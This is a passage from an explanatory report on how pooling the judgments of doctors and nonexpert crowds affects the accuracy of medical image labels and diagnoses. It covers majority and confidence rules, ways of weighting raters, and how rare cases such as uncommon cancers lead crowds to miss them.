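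A developer who combines specialists with much weaker raters creates a group with unequal skill, so the 2015 result does not show that the group will outperform its best specialist.

But the best doctor is much easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. If a radiologist's true detection rate is 76%, the rate measured in a test with 27 cancers has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the top scorer may simply have been lucky. If nobody knows who is best, the realistic alternative to pooling is one doctor picked more or less at random, and groups beat that doctor in all these studies of cancer images.

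### Following the most confident doctor

When two doctors disagree, there is no majority to follow. One solution is to ask both how sure they are and follow the more confident one. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this on pairs of people who had done a visual task separately and never spoke to each other. Following the more confident person in each pair gave better results than the better performer achieved alone.

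The rule backfired when most people were wrong. Koriat explains that people feel more confident in an answer that most others would also give, whether or not it is correct. When a melanoma looks like a harmless mole, the doctors who call it harmless may therefore be more confident, and the rule will choose their answer.

The 2016 reanalysis of cancer diagnoses tested this confidence rule alongside the majority rule and found similar results for both. Following the most confident doctor in a group was more accurate than following the best one when the group's members were similarly accurate, and less accurate when they were not.

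Outside cancer images, the evidence for using confidence is mixed. In *The potential of collective intelligence in emergency medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017), medical students diagnosed emergency cases. The confidence rule worked best in groups of up to four. Choosing the most common diagnosis worked best in larger groups, where five students together scored 22 percentage points higher than one. Among family doctors, as described below, confidence was much less useful. Before using confidence, a developer should check, on cases with known answers, that the more confident raters are right more often.

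### Agreement between doctors and "wicked" cases

Doctors who agree more with their colleagues tend to be more accurate, so a developer can choose raters without needing biopsy results by keeping those who agree most with the others. Kurvers and colleagues tested this in 2019 on the same 101 radiologists and on 40 dermatologists with at least five years' experience examining magnified skin images.

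Between 20 and 30 cases were enough to pick out good raters reliably. This is far fewer than it takes to measure one person's accuracy precisely, because the aim is only to choose raters who are better than average. The method also worked for groups, since groups of three whose members often agreed made better majority decisions than those whose members often disagreed.

The high-agreement groups did better because their members were more accurate as individuals, which outweighed the loss of variety. Kurvers and colleagues also found that accurate doctors resemble each other, while inaccurate ones make many different mistakes, so disagreement is often a sign of poor skill. Among doctors of equal skill, a group would still benefit from members who make different mistakes.

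The method works when most doctors are right ("kind" cases) but not when the doctor who recognises the disease is outnumbered ("wicked" cases). Cino and colleagues deliberately chose difficult skin images, and on these a dermatologist who recognised every melanoma would often have looked like a poor rater.

Because wicked cases are the minority, a doctor who is good at them can still have high agreement overall. The risk is greatest if a developer selects raters only for agreement and then has them label a disease that most of them overlook. Kurvers and colleagues point to a possible remedy from work by Prelec and others, which is to look for answers that are more popular than people predicted. If dermatologists expect 10% of their colleagues to say "melanoma" and 30% do, the surplus suggests that the minority has information the others lack. None of the cancer reanalyses tested this, so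 its value for rare cancers is uncertain.

### Depending less on which doctor reads the image

A patient's result can depend on which doctor is on duty, since doctors differ in skill and in response bias (how readily they call something cancer). In 2021 Kurvers and colleagues examined whether pooling reduces these differences. They repeatedly drew two random doctors, or two random groups, and compared their results on the same set of images.

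Two individual radiologists differed in sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average, as did two dermatologists. Two groups of five differed by about 6 points, a reduction of 52% for breast cancer and 54% for skin cancer. Differences in response bias also shrank substantially. A patient's diagnosis would therefore depend less on which doctors made it.

Pooling did not change the radiologists' average response bias and changed the dermatologists' only slightly. Pooling cancels out one doctor's unusual caution or boldness, but if the whole profession flags too few cases, a majority vote will too.

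Radiologists disagreed about a large share of the mammograms. On 71 of 155, two randomly chosen radiologists had at least a 40% chance of giving different answers, which means that between about 28% and 72% of all the radiologists recalled the woman. Wolf and colleagues suggest saving time by having two radiologists read each mammogram and calling in more only when they disagree. On these 155 mammograms, the first two would have disagreed roughly 18% to 45% of the time, so this approach would save a worthwhile amount of time, but extra readers would still often be needed.

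Kurvers and colleagues warn that when most individuals are wrong, pooling their answers produces the wrong answer more consistently and could make people trust it more. For a system that learns from the labels, consistent errors could be worse than inconsistent labels. If one dermatologist labelled each image, some of the melanomas that most dermatologists overlook would be labelled correctly in the training data, but fewer would be with a majority vote.

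### Diagnoses with hundreds of possible answers

Most diagnosis involves choosing among many possible conditions. A patient with chest pain could have any of dozens, and a doctor usually lists several in order of likelihood. To pool such lists, researchers give each diagnosis 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, then add up the points. If one doctor puts sleep apnoea second and another puts it first, it scores 1.5 and may top the group's list.

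*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to 1,572 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. Of the 2,069 participants, about 21% were fully trained doctors, 59% were doctors in training and 20% were students. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first three on the list. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, groups of two 75%, groups of five about 80%, and groups of nine 85.6%. When only the first diagnosis counted, groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time.

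On 166 cases in the same data, a single specialist in the relevant field, such as a cardiologist judging a heart case, was right 66.3% of the time. The combined lists of two people from other fields were right 77.7% of the time, and those of nine were right 85.5% of the time.

The specialists had little advantage over individuals from other fields, who were right on 63.9% of the same cases, only 2.4 percentage points less often. The result therefore shows that several people do better than one when everybody is about equally good. It provides little evidence on whether several nonexperts could replace one expert on tasks where a specialist is far better than other doctors, and none about lay people, since everyone on the platform was a doctor or a medical student. Fully trained doctors did no better overall than doctors in training, at 63.9% against 65.5%, while medical students were right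 55.8% of the time.

The researchers' scoring also favoured groups. Doctors describe the same disease in different words, so someone has to decide which answers match. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, point out that Barnett and colleagues merged different names for the correct diagnosis but not for the wrong ones. If two doctors correctly wrote "obstructive sleep apnoea" and "OSA", their points were added together, but if two others wrongly wrote "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing, their points stayed separate. In practice nobody would know in advance which diagnosis was correct, and therefore which names to merge.

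Kurvers and colleagues therefore built software that matches every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms, without knowing which diagnosis is correct. They could match the correct diagnosis in 1,333 of the 1,572 cases. One person now had the right diagnosis among the first three 46% of the time, and a group of ten had it 76% of the time. This gain of 30 percentage points is larger than the 23 points in the earlier study, so the uneven merging cannot explain the benefit of pooling. Part of the larger gain may come from the software, which discarded about one in seven answers for lack of an exact match. Discarding a correct answer lowers a lone doctor's score more than that of a group whose other members used the standard term.

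Seniority again made little difference. On 62 cases completed by at least three students, three doctors in training and three fully trained doctors, the fully trained doctors were slightly better at putting the right diagnosis first, but no better at including it in the first two or three. Groups of two or three did better than individuals at every level of training. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that the expert panel that chose the cases may have excluded very difficult or rare ones.

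One advantage of open-ended questions for pooling is that wrong answers can scatter. If 40% of doctors give the correct diagnosis and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong ones, the correct diagnosis is the most common and a large group will choose it. If the 60% all favour the same wrong diagnosis, a large group will almost always be wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every mistake counts towards it.

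### Family doctors and patients played by actors

Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, found that the benefit of pooling diagnoses varied greatly from case to case. They used data from two earlier experiments with British family doctors. In one, 260 doctors worked through nine written cases on a computer, asking for the patient's history and test results. In the other, 30 doctors interviewed actors who played 12 patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The researchers formed virtual groups of three to nine doctors and took the most common diagnosis as the group's answer.

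On average, groups beat individuals in both experiments, and larger groups did better. Individual doctors were right 63% of the time on the written cases but only 48% of the time with the actors, and this affected how much pooling helped. Pooling improved accuracy on eight of the nine written cases but lowered it on five of the 12 cases with actors. Those five tended to be the harder cases, where a wrong diagnosis was more popular than the right one.

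Some of the doctors also had software that suggested diagnoses based on the patient's age, sex and main symptom. With the actors, these suggestions raised individual accuracy from 48% to 57% and cut the number of cases that pooling made worse from five to two. Giving doctors better information before they vote can therefore turn some wicked cases into kind ones, which adding more doctors cannot do.

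Blanchard and colleagues also tried following the most confident doctor and the most experienced one. Following the most confident doctor helped slightly on the written cases and not at all with the actors. Following the most experienced doctor gave worse results than picking a doctor at random, because doctors with more years in practice were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The researchers suggest that long experience may bias doctors towards diagnoses they have seen often, or that the older doctors' training was less recent. An overseer who weights votes by years in practice could make a pool less accurate.

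All these scores treat every wrong diagnosis as equally bad. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a blood clot in the lung. A doctor who mistakes it for pneumonia will prescribe antibiotics, which do nothing for the clot, while one who mistakes it for a heart attack may give a clot-dissolving drug, which could help the patient. A pool that makes fewer mistakes overall could still do more harm if its remaining mistakes are like the pneumonia diagnosis.

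### What virtual groups cannot show

Doctors in a virtual group never talk to each other. Wolf and colleagues consider this an advantage, because discussion takes time and can lead people to go along with the group, but their data did not let them compare votes with discussions. A vote also loses the reasons behind each answer. If one radiologist notices a faint cluster of white specks that two others overlooked, pointing it out might change their minds, but in a virtual group that radiologist is outvoted.

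The cases also contain far more disease than a screening clinic sees. Of the 155 mammograms that Kurvers and colleagues analysed, 27 (17%) showed cancer, as did 27 of the 108 skin lesions (25%). If a group of five radiologists finds 86.1% of cancers and recalls 33.6% of healthy women, about 35% of the women it recalls will have cancer when the prevalence is 17%, but only 2.5% will when the prevalence is 1%. This calculation assumes that doctors would behave the same way in a clinic. They may flag fewer cases when they rarely see a cancer, and recorded test readings cannot show whether they do. The readers may also be unusual, since only 101 of the 409 radiologists invited to the mammography study completed it.

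The simulations also don't include the cost of the extra readings. A second read of DERM's decisions costs £17, and at that price five readings of an image would cost £85. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development notes that dermatologists would have to look at their colleagues' patients as well as their own, though the researchers argue that online platforms could keep the work manageable. Blanchard and colleagues point out that in general practice, waiting for more opinions could prolong a patient's suffering or make treatment less effective. They suggest that the first doctor could send a written description to two or more others, but it is unclear who should then combine the answers.

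Delay matters much less when doctors are labeling images for an AI, because no patient is waiting. A developer could send disputed images to more doctors, or ask the doctors who disagreed to explain why. The extra readings would still take up specialists' time, which is the main reason developers look for cheaper raters.

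## Nonexpert crowds reading medical images

One way to get more readings of an image for less money is to ask people with fewer qualifications. Several research groups have tried this with hundreds of people at a time, recruited through websites and phone apps, and some have reported that nonexpert crowds match or beat specialists. But most of these crowds had some training, and one included many specialists.

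### A nonexpert crowd full of dermatologists

Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, recruited people to diagnose skin lesions on a training website. Of the 2,497 who registered, 44% were board-certified dermatologists, 26% were training to become dermatologists, and 17% were general practitioners. About half, 1,245 people, completed the main test.

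The researchers counted people as experts only if they had more than ten years' experience with a dermatoscope, the magnifying device that produced the images. By that rule there were 37 experts and 1,208 nonexperts. If dermatologists were as common among those who finished as among those who registered, more than 500 of the nonexperts were qualified dermatologists.

In each round of the test, people saw 30 images and had 25 seconds to choose one of seven diagnoses for each. Twelve of the 30 showed cancer or pre-cancer. The researchers then formed virtual groups by drawing answers at random for each image, and used the most common diagnosis as the group's answer.

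| | Correct diagnosis | Cancers and pre-cancers flagged | Harmless lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nonexpert | 58.6% | 73.1% | 77.4% |
| Four nonexperts | 64.9% | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| Eight nonexperts | 68.5% | 76.9% | 80.1% |
| One expert | 68.4% | 74.0% | 85.8% |

Eight pooled nonexperts named the right disease as often as one expert did. They flagged slightly more of the dangerous lesions but raised more false alarms. Among 1,000 patients of whom 60 had cancer, the pool would find on average 1.7 more cancers than the expert and raise about 54 more false alarms. The pool is therefore the better choice only if missing one cancer is worse than raising about 31 false alarms. The expert's balanced accuracy was slightly higher (79.9% against 78.5%), and an expert who flagged lesions more readily might have matched the pool's sensitivity.

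Pooling raised sensitivity only from 73.1% to 76.9%. If eight people with 73.1% sensitivity had voted only on whether each lesion was dangerous, and their errors had been independent, the majority would have flagged about 91% of the dangerous ones. Shared errors probably explain much of the shortfall, but the voting rule may have contributed. Suppose two people say melanoma, two say basal cell carcinoma (a common and less deadly skin cancer), one says pre-cancer and three say mole. Five of the eight think the lesion is dangerous, but "mole" wins with three votes. A developer who mainly wants to catch cancer should add up the votes for all the dangerous diagnoses before comparing them with the rest.

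Rinner and colleagues could not test a pool of experts, because fewer than two experts on average had judged each image. Such a pool would probably have outperformed the single expert in the table, since groups of dermatologists outperformed individuals in the 2015 reanalysis.

The skill gap that the nonexperts had to close was also modest. In a newer comparison described in HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, readers with less than three years' experience were right 68.2% of the time, and experts with more than ten years' experience were right 74.2% of the time. Pooling can evidently close a gap of six to ten percentage points between less and more experienced doctors, but that is weak evidence that it could close the gap between someone with no medical training and a dermatologist.

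### Medical students on a phone app

DiagnosUs is a phone app on which people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. Its developer, Centaur Labs, offers the labels as a service to medical institutions. In 2023 Duhaime, the company's chief executive, and colleagues published an experiment on skin lesions whose title began "Nonexpert crowds outperform expert individuals". Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood reanalysed the data a year later in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*.

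Of the 315 participants, 56.5% were medical students and 8.8% were preparing for medical school. About 10% were doctors or nurse practitioners, and 10.3% said they had no medical experience. Almost two-thirds had no experience in dermatology. This mix seems typical of the app. In an article by Winn, Duhaime estimates that about half of its users are medical students and that most of the rest are doctors, nurses and others.

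The app taught people the task while it collected their answers. Three-quarters of the images came from a training set with known diagnoses, and the app showed the correct answer after each one. The rest came from a set of 1,511 test images, and the app gave no feedback on these. People did not know in advance which kind they were looking at, so they had a reason to try equally hard on both. Each day, the ten people who did best on the training images won between $1 and $40, if they had labelled at least 100 images.

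A small group of 60 people made 77% of the decisions, and one person made almost 10%, so the medical students' share of the decisions may differ a lot from their share of the participants. The more active people were usually more accurate. Those who labelled up to 100 training images were right about 35% of the time on the test images, compared with about 65% for those who labelled between 1,000 and 3,000.

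One randomly chosen answer per image was right 56.9% of the time. The most common answer was right 74.9% of the time with eight answers per image and 78.2% with all the answers, about 24 per image. Hasan and colleagues cite an average of 74.7% for dermatologists in an earlier study.

The 2023 title is fair if it refers to crowds and average individuals, but it is easy to read too much into it. The study compares about 24 answers from the crowd with one from a dermatologist. Hasan and colleagues did not compare the crowd with the best dermatologist or with a pool of dermatologists, and their range for the dermatologists' average, 70.8% to 78.6%, includes the crowd's score.

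The comparison also uses plain accuracy on a test set made up mostly of ordinary moles, which lowers the score of a dermatologist who calls doubtful moles melanoma to be safe. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that clinicians did give up specificity to avoid missing cancers. The crowd's balanced accuracy was 78.2%, so it did not get its score by answering "mole" too often, but there is no matching figure for the dermatologists.

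The low cost is easier to establish. The prizes came to $1,750 over 14 days, or 1.2 cents per decision. Three-quarters of the decisions were on images whose diagnosis was already known, so each useful decision cost about 5 cents. Eight useful decisions cost about 39 cents, far less than one reading by a dermatologist. The prize money doesn't cover obtaining the 10,015 training images with known diagnoses, and a developer working on a new disease might not have such images.

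### Selecting and weighting the raters

The app recorded how well each person did on the training images, so Hasan and colleagues could test whether it is better to drop weaker raters, give them less weight, or count everyone equally.

| Rule for each test image | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at random | 56.9% | 53.9% |
| Only the rater with the best training score | 78.0% | 69.0% |
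| Everyone, with equal votes | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Everyone, weighted by each person's pattern of errors | 79.0% | 78.9% |

Using only the best-trained rater's answer for each image was as accurate as taking a simple vote of the whole crowd, and more accurate than the average dermatologist. But balanced accuracy was nine percentage points lower than with the vote, because the best-trained raters more often missed the less common diagnoses.

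The three rarest diagnoses in the test set were harmless blood-vessel growths (35 images), harmless fibrous lumps (44) and a pre-cancer (43). Each counts for a seventh of balanced accuracy, the same as melanoma, which had 171 images. A rater's balanced accuracy can therefore fall without the rater missing more melanomas.

Hasan and colleagues also used the area under the curve to measure how well the votes separated dangerous lesions from harmless ones. This is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous lesion gets a larger share of "dangerous" votes than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Using a single rater produces many ties, because each vote can only be "dangerous" or "harmless". The area under the curve was 0.784 with only the best-trained rater, 0.938 with the best 13, and 0.930 with the best 21.

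When selected raters' votes counted equally, accuracy peaked at 80.3% with the best seven raters, and balanced accuracy peaked at 79.6% with the best eleven. Adding more raters made the results slightly worse. Weighting votes by training accuracy reduced this loss, so it is a useful safeguard for a developer who doesn't know the ideal number of raters.

Among the rules that ignored how common each diagnosis is, the most accurate took the four best-trained raters for each image and weighted their answers by each person's pattern of errors. Its accuracy was 80.5%. The two most active people on the app show why the pattern matters. Both recognised about 52% of the melanomas in the training set, but one mistook 17.9% of moles for melanoma and the other only 9.2%, so a "melanoma" vote from the second person is stronger evidence.

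This rule was right on about 35 more of the 1,511 images than a simple vote, a small gain for a rule that needs a lot of data. Hasan and colleagues found that it did worse than simple voting unless each person had labelled more than 500 training images. Weighting people by overall accuracy needed only about 20 images per person to match simple voting, but it did worse with one to five. A developer with few known answers should probably give everyone an equal vote.

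When everyone's votes were included, weighting them by error patterns gave a different answer from simple voting on 6% of the images, although the two rules' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Adjusting the weights for the prevalence of each diagnosis raised accuracy but lowered balanced accuracy because it favoured moles over rarer diagnoses, so the most accurate rule may not be the safest for a developer concerned about rare cancers.

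### Crowds with more people from outside medicine

A later DiagnosUs study included more people with no medical background; only 45% of its 426 app users reported medical experience. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked the users to look for B-lines, bright streaks on an ultrasound scan that can indicate congested lungs. Each clip showed no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged B-lines.

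The researchers counted someone's vote only if that person had matched at least 80% of the known labels on recent clips. This left 114 people and about a third of the votes. People who reported medical experience made up 53% of this group and cast 65% of its votes. The other 35% came from people who reported none.

Six specialists had labelled the same clips, and their majority label was the reference standard. On 198 test clips, the crowd matched it 87.9% of the time, while individual specialists matched it 77.2% to 90.9% of the time, averaging 85.0%. But each specialist's own vote counted toward the reference standard, which inflated the specialists' scores, so Duggan and colleagues rescored each one against the majority of the other five. The specialists' average fell to 80.8% and their best score to 86.4%, while the crowd scored 87.4%.

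In this experiment, a crowd did as well as the best of six specialists, which is a stronger result than beating their average. But the difference of one percentage point amounts to only two clips. The crowd had practised on the panel's labels, and its members had earned their votes by agreeing with those labels. So the experiment shows that selected nonexperts can learn to reproduce a panel's labels, which may be all a developer needs to label more clips the same way. It can't show whether they would notice something the panel had overlooked.

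In Kentley, Weber and colleagues' *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (2023), DiagnosUs users looked for structures such as dots, lines and blood vessels in moles and melanomas, but did not have to diagnose the lesions. Among the 190 who gave their occupation, 38% were medical students, 12% were doctors (including two dermatologists), and 10% were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The remaining 40% chose "other" or "other healthcare student", so it is unclear how many were lay people. The researchers acknowledge that the crowd was not truly untrained.

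The researchers had first asked dermatologists to look for 31 specific structures, but the dermatologists often disagreed. The researchers merged these structures into nine broader types and dropped three on which agreement was still poor. For the remaining six, typical agreement between a crowd member and the majority of five dermatologists ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 on the kappa scale. Typical agreement between two dermatologists was lower, at 0.44 to 0.79, but this doesn't mean that the crowd was better, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion and therefore easier to agree with. The researchers had also dropped anyone who scored below 83% on images with clear expert answers and had chosen the images for their quality.

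The results for blood vessels show that a crowd can be consistently wrong. Agreement about vessels was typically 0.80 between two crowd members and 0.79 between two dermatologists, but only 0.73 between a crowd member and the dermatologists' majority. The app's tutorial left out several of the six forms that vessels take, which may be why crowd members made the same mistakes.

### Blood cells on Mechanical Turk

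The crowd most likely to consist mainly of lay people comes from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In *Crowdsourced human-based computational approach for tagging peripheral blood smear sample images*, Buades Rubio, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues (2025) paid workers one cent per pair of images to classify red blood cells from people with sickle cell disease, which bends some cells into a crescent shape. Workers needed a good record on the platform but no medical qualification. They read instructions with example pictures, then labeled each cell "circular", "elongated" or "other". Five workers judged each of 848 cells, and a medical specialist's labels served as the reference standard.

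| Type of cell | One worker | Majority of five | Majority of five, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular (normal) | 86.7% | 91.7% | 98.1% |
| Elongated | 67.6% | 70.7% | 80.7% |
| Other deformed shape | 61.2% | 64.0% | 70.3% |

Pooling the workers' votes raised accuracy on every cell type, but by much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. The gain was five percentage points on normal cells and only about three on deformed cells.

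The workers were better at noticing that something was wrong with a cell than at naming the problem. They mislabeled deformed cells about a third of the time, but often by choosing the wrong kind of deformity. They called deformed cells normal only 10% of the time. Buades Rubio and colleagues consider this mistake more dangerous because a doctor might then withhold treatment.

Workers were more often right when more of them agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.98 at separating normal from deformed cells when all five agreed, 0.83 when four did, and 0.42 when three did. The researchers suggest having a specialist review only the cells on which fewer than four workers agreed, which were 19% of the total. This method would still miss any abnormal cell that four or five workers agreed was normal.

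### Training and testing nonexperts

Mechanical Turk workers who classified many cells were no more accurate than those who classified few. On DiagnosUs, the most active people were much more accurate than the rest. This may be because the app shows people their mistakes, or because those who find the task easy are more likely to carry on and compete for prizes. Neither study can separate the effect of practice from differences in who chose to continue.

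Feedback is now a standard part of training on the DiagnosUs app. In *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs*, users learned to outline skin damaged by a complication of transplants. They first saw eight photographs with a dermatologist's notes on what to look for. After each outline they drew, the app showed them the expert's outline and a score.

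Feedback can also spread mistakes. In the lung study, once enough of the top-scoring users agreed on an unlabelled clip, the app treated their answer as correct, showed it to other users, and used it to score them. This provides more practice material without extra work for specialists. But if the top users share a misconception, newcomers will learn it, and those who disagree may lose their votes. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping some specialist-labelled clips out of training and using them only to check the crowd.

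A crowd worker's record on other tasks is a poor substitute for a test on the task itself. *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images* compared ordinary Mechanical Turk workers with those who had "master" status, which the platform awards for good past work. Ordinary workers distinguished photographs of healthy and unhealthy eyes with an area under the curve of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for masters. Ordinary workers who had to complete training first reached only 0.94.

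Speed is another possible way to decide which answers to trust. Rinner and colleagues called an answer slow if it took longer than the person's average time. Single nonexperts were right 61.4% of the time when they answered quickly and 51.9% when they answered slowly. The researchers suggest leaving out slow answers, but this made almost no difference in groups of eight, which were right 68.4% of the time using only fast answers and 68.5% using all answers. People probably slow down because an image is difficult, so discarding slow answers would mostly remove votes from the images that need the most votes. Kentley and colleagues propose a better use of response times, which is to send an image to an expert when people take a long time over it and disagree.

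### Tasks that suit untrained people

Lay people do best when the target is visible in a single image and easy to show in an example. *Applications of crowdsourcing in health* describes a game in which lay players, after a short tutorial, looked for red blood cells infected with malaria. Together they found 95.1% of the infected cells and correctly identified 99.4% of the healthy ones. Kentley and colleagues cite a similar project in which South Korean school students, after three hours' training, diagnosed infected cells about as accurately as experts. They also cite a crowd that outlined abdominal organs on CT scans about as well as a radiologist.

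If only one blood cell in a thousand were infected, though, about six of every seven cells the malaria players flagged would be healthy. Their work would still help narrow down what a specialist has to check, but a single flagged cell would not be enough for a diagnosis.

Results get worse as abnormalities become less obvious. Buades Rubio and colleagues cite a study in which untrained workers spotted 96% of severely abnormal photographs of the retina. In the later retinal study, sensitivity was 87% and specificity was 71% across all grades of image. At that specificity, a screening programme would send 29% of people with healthy eyes for further checks.

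The later study also asked workers to mark where each abnormality was. Their combined marks overlapped most with the experts' when the researchers included every area that at least a quarter of the workers had marked, so a low threshold worked better for this task than requiring a majority.

Untrained people have more trouble choosing between categories that look alike, such as two kinds of deformed blood cell, or recognising a form that their tutorial left out. None of these studies required them to combine an image with a patient's symptoms and history. The results therefore support using lay people to mark visible features and sort out clear cases, while specialists decide what the features mean.

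Sending only disputed cases to specialists works as long as the crowd disagrees about the cases it gets wrong. In the experiment on cancerous blood cells that Epping and colleagues describe, groups of DiagnosUs users missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did, so a specialist who reviewed only close votes might never have seen many of those cells.

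## Experiments on why crowds miss rare serious cases

People are more likely to miss a cancer when cancers are rare among the images they judge, because they say "negative" more readily. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It usually also leads to fewer false alarms. The effect pushes everyone in a crowd towards the same mistake, so extra votes may not correct it.

### A change in willingness to say "yes"

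Radiology researchers first raised the concern that people miss targets more often when targets are rare. Psychologists took it up in 2005, when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested people on simulated baggage screening. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that held a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold.

People could miss more because they become worse at telling the images apart, or because they demand stronger evidence before saying "yes". Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures the two separately:

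discrimination *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]/2

The hit rate is the same as sensitivity, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A criterion above zero means the person leans towards "no". Someone who finds 84% of cancers and wrongly flags 16% of healthy images has a discrimination of 2 and a criterion of 0. If that person's criterion rises to 0.5 while discrimination stays the same, misses rise from 16% to 31% and false alarms fall from 16% to 7%.

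The prevalence effect is mostly a shift in people's criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "no" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their discrimination did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

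This is fairly good news for anyone who pools judgments. If people can still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before, their answers contain the information needed to find the cancers, and a better way of collecting or combining those answers might recover it.

### Experts are affected too

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested breast radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into a hospital's screening queue. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Later, six of them read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

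The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. Virtual groups built from test readings may therefore find more cancers than the same doctors would in a screening clinic.

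*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, tried to spot blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Partway through, the researchers lowered the share of blast cells from 50% to 20% without telling the participants. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more inclined to say a cell was not a blast cell after the drop, though the professionals shifted less. Professionals who reviewed more than 1,000 blood samples a year also shifted. Without feedback, neither group reliably changed.

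People evidently need some way of learning that the target is rare. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiment learned this from feedback. A radiologist in a screening clinic gets little immediate feedback but knows from experience that cancer is uncommon. In the blood-cell experiment, the professionals who began without feedback leaned towards "no" from the start, even though half the cells were blasts. Perhaps they were used to seeing few blasts at work.

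Experts and novices may lean towards "no" for different reasons. Trueblood, Eichbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making*, tested 96 students and 19 laboratory professionals on identifying blast cells. They fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to choose an answer. The students mostly started closer to the answer they expected to be common. The professionals mostly interpreted the evidence differently, so how much a cell looked like a blast to them depended on how common blasts were. According to Trueblood (2022), in *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*, the professionals took the test only at 50% and 90% prevalence, so this result shows how they behave when blasts are very common and only suggests what they do when blasts are rare.

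The distinction affects which corrections work. Trueblood describes a method that replaces a person's answer about a cell with that person's usual answer about similar cells. The method raised the students' accuracy by up to six percentage points, but at 50% prevalence it lowered the professionals' accuracy from 90% to 86% or less. Trueblood suggests that the students' errors were more random, while the professionals tended to misjudge whole groups of similar cells.

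Some experiments have found no prevalence effect or a reversed one. In Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, radiologists and novices looked for three kinds of lesion whose prevalence ranged from 2% to 40%. The novices missed all three about equally often, while the radiologists missed the most common kind more often than the others. In *Hip fracture or not?*, specialists became less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but doctors from other fields became more willing. The effect is common but not universal, so developers should measure it for their own raters and task.

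### Larger crowds that missed more cancer cells

Epping and colleagues reanalysed the students' answers from the 2021 experiments to study the effects of pooling them. The crowds in this part of their work were undergraduates at Vanderbilt University, not users of the DiagnosUs labelling app. In one experiment, 39 students judged cells at 25%, 50% and 75% prevalence. In the other, 57 students judged cells at 50% and then at either 10% or 90%. The researchers told the students the prevalence before each block of images and gave no feedback after practice.

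For each cell, a computer drew seven students' answers at random and took the majority, then repeated the draw 100 times. In most conditions, crowds made fewer misses and fewer false alarms than individuals did. But when only 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and crowds of three, five and seven missed progressively more. When 90% were blasts, individuals raised false alarms on more than half of the non-blast cells, and crowds did so even more often.

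Condorcet's formula predicts this, because a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when each voter is right less than half the time. The average student found 48.9% of the blast cells at 10% prevalence, so the formula predicts that a majority vote would find 48.4% with three students and 47.6% with seven. The predicted loss is small because 48.9% is close to half.

Rarity can therefore turn a case that most people would recognise into a "wicked" one, where the majority is wrong. The radiologists in the clinic missed 30% of cancers on average. Because that is well below half, a majority vote should still help them overall, but it would do little for the cancers that most of them overlook.

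Sending only close votes to a specialist would not catch all of these misses. If each of seven students has a 70% chance of missing a particular blast cell, they will vote at least six to one for "healthy" about a third of the time.

### Balanced feedback

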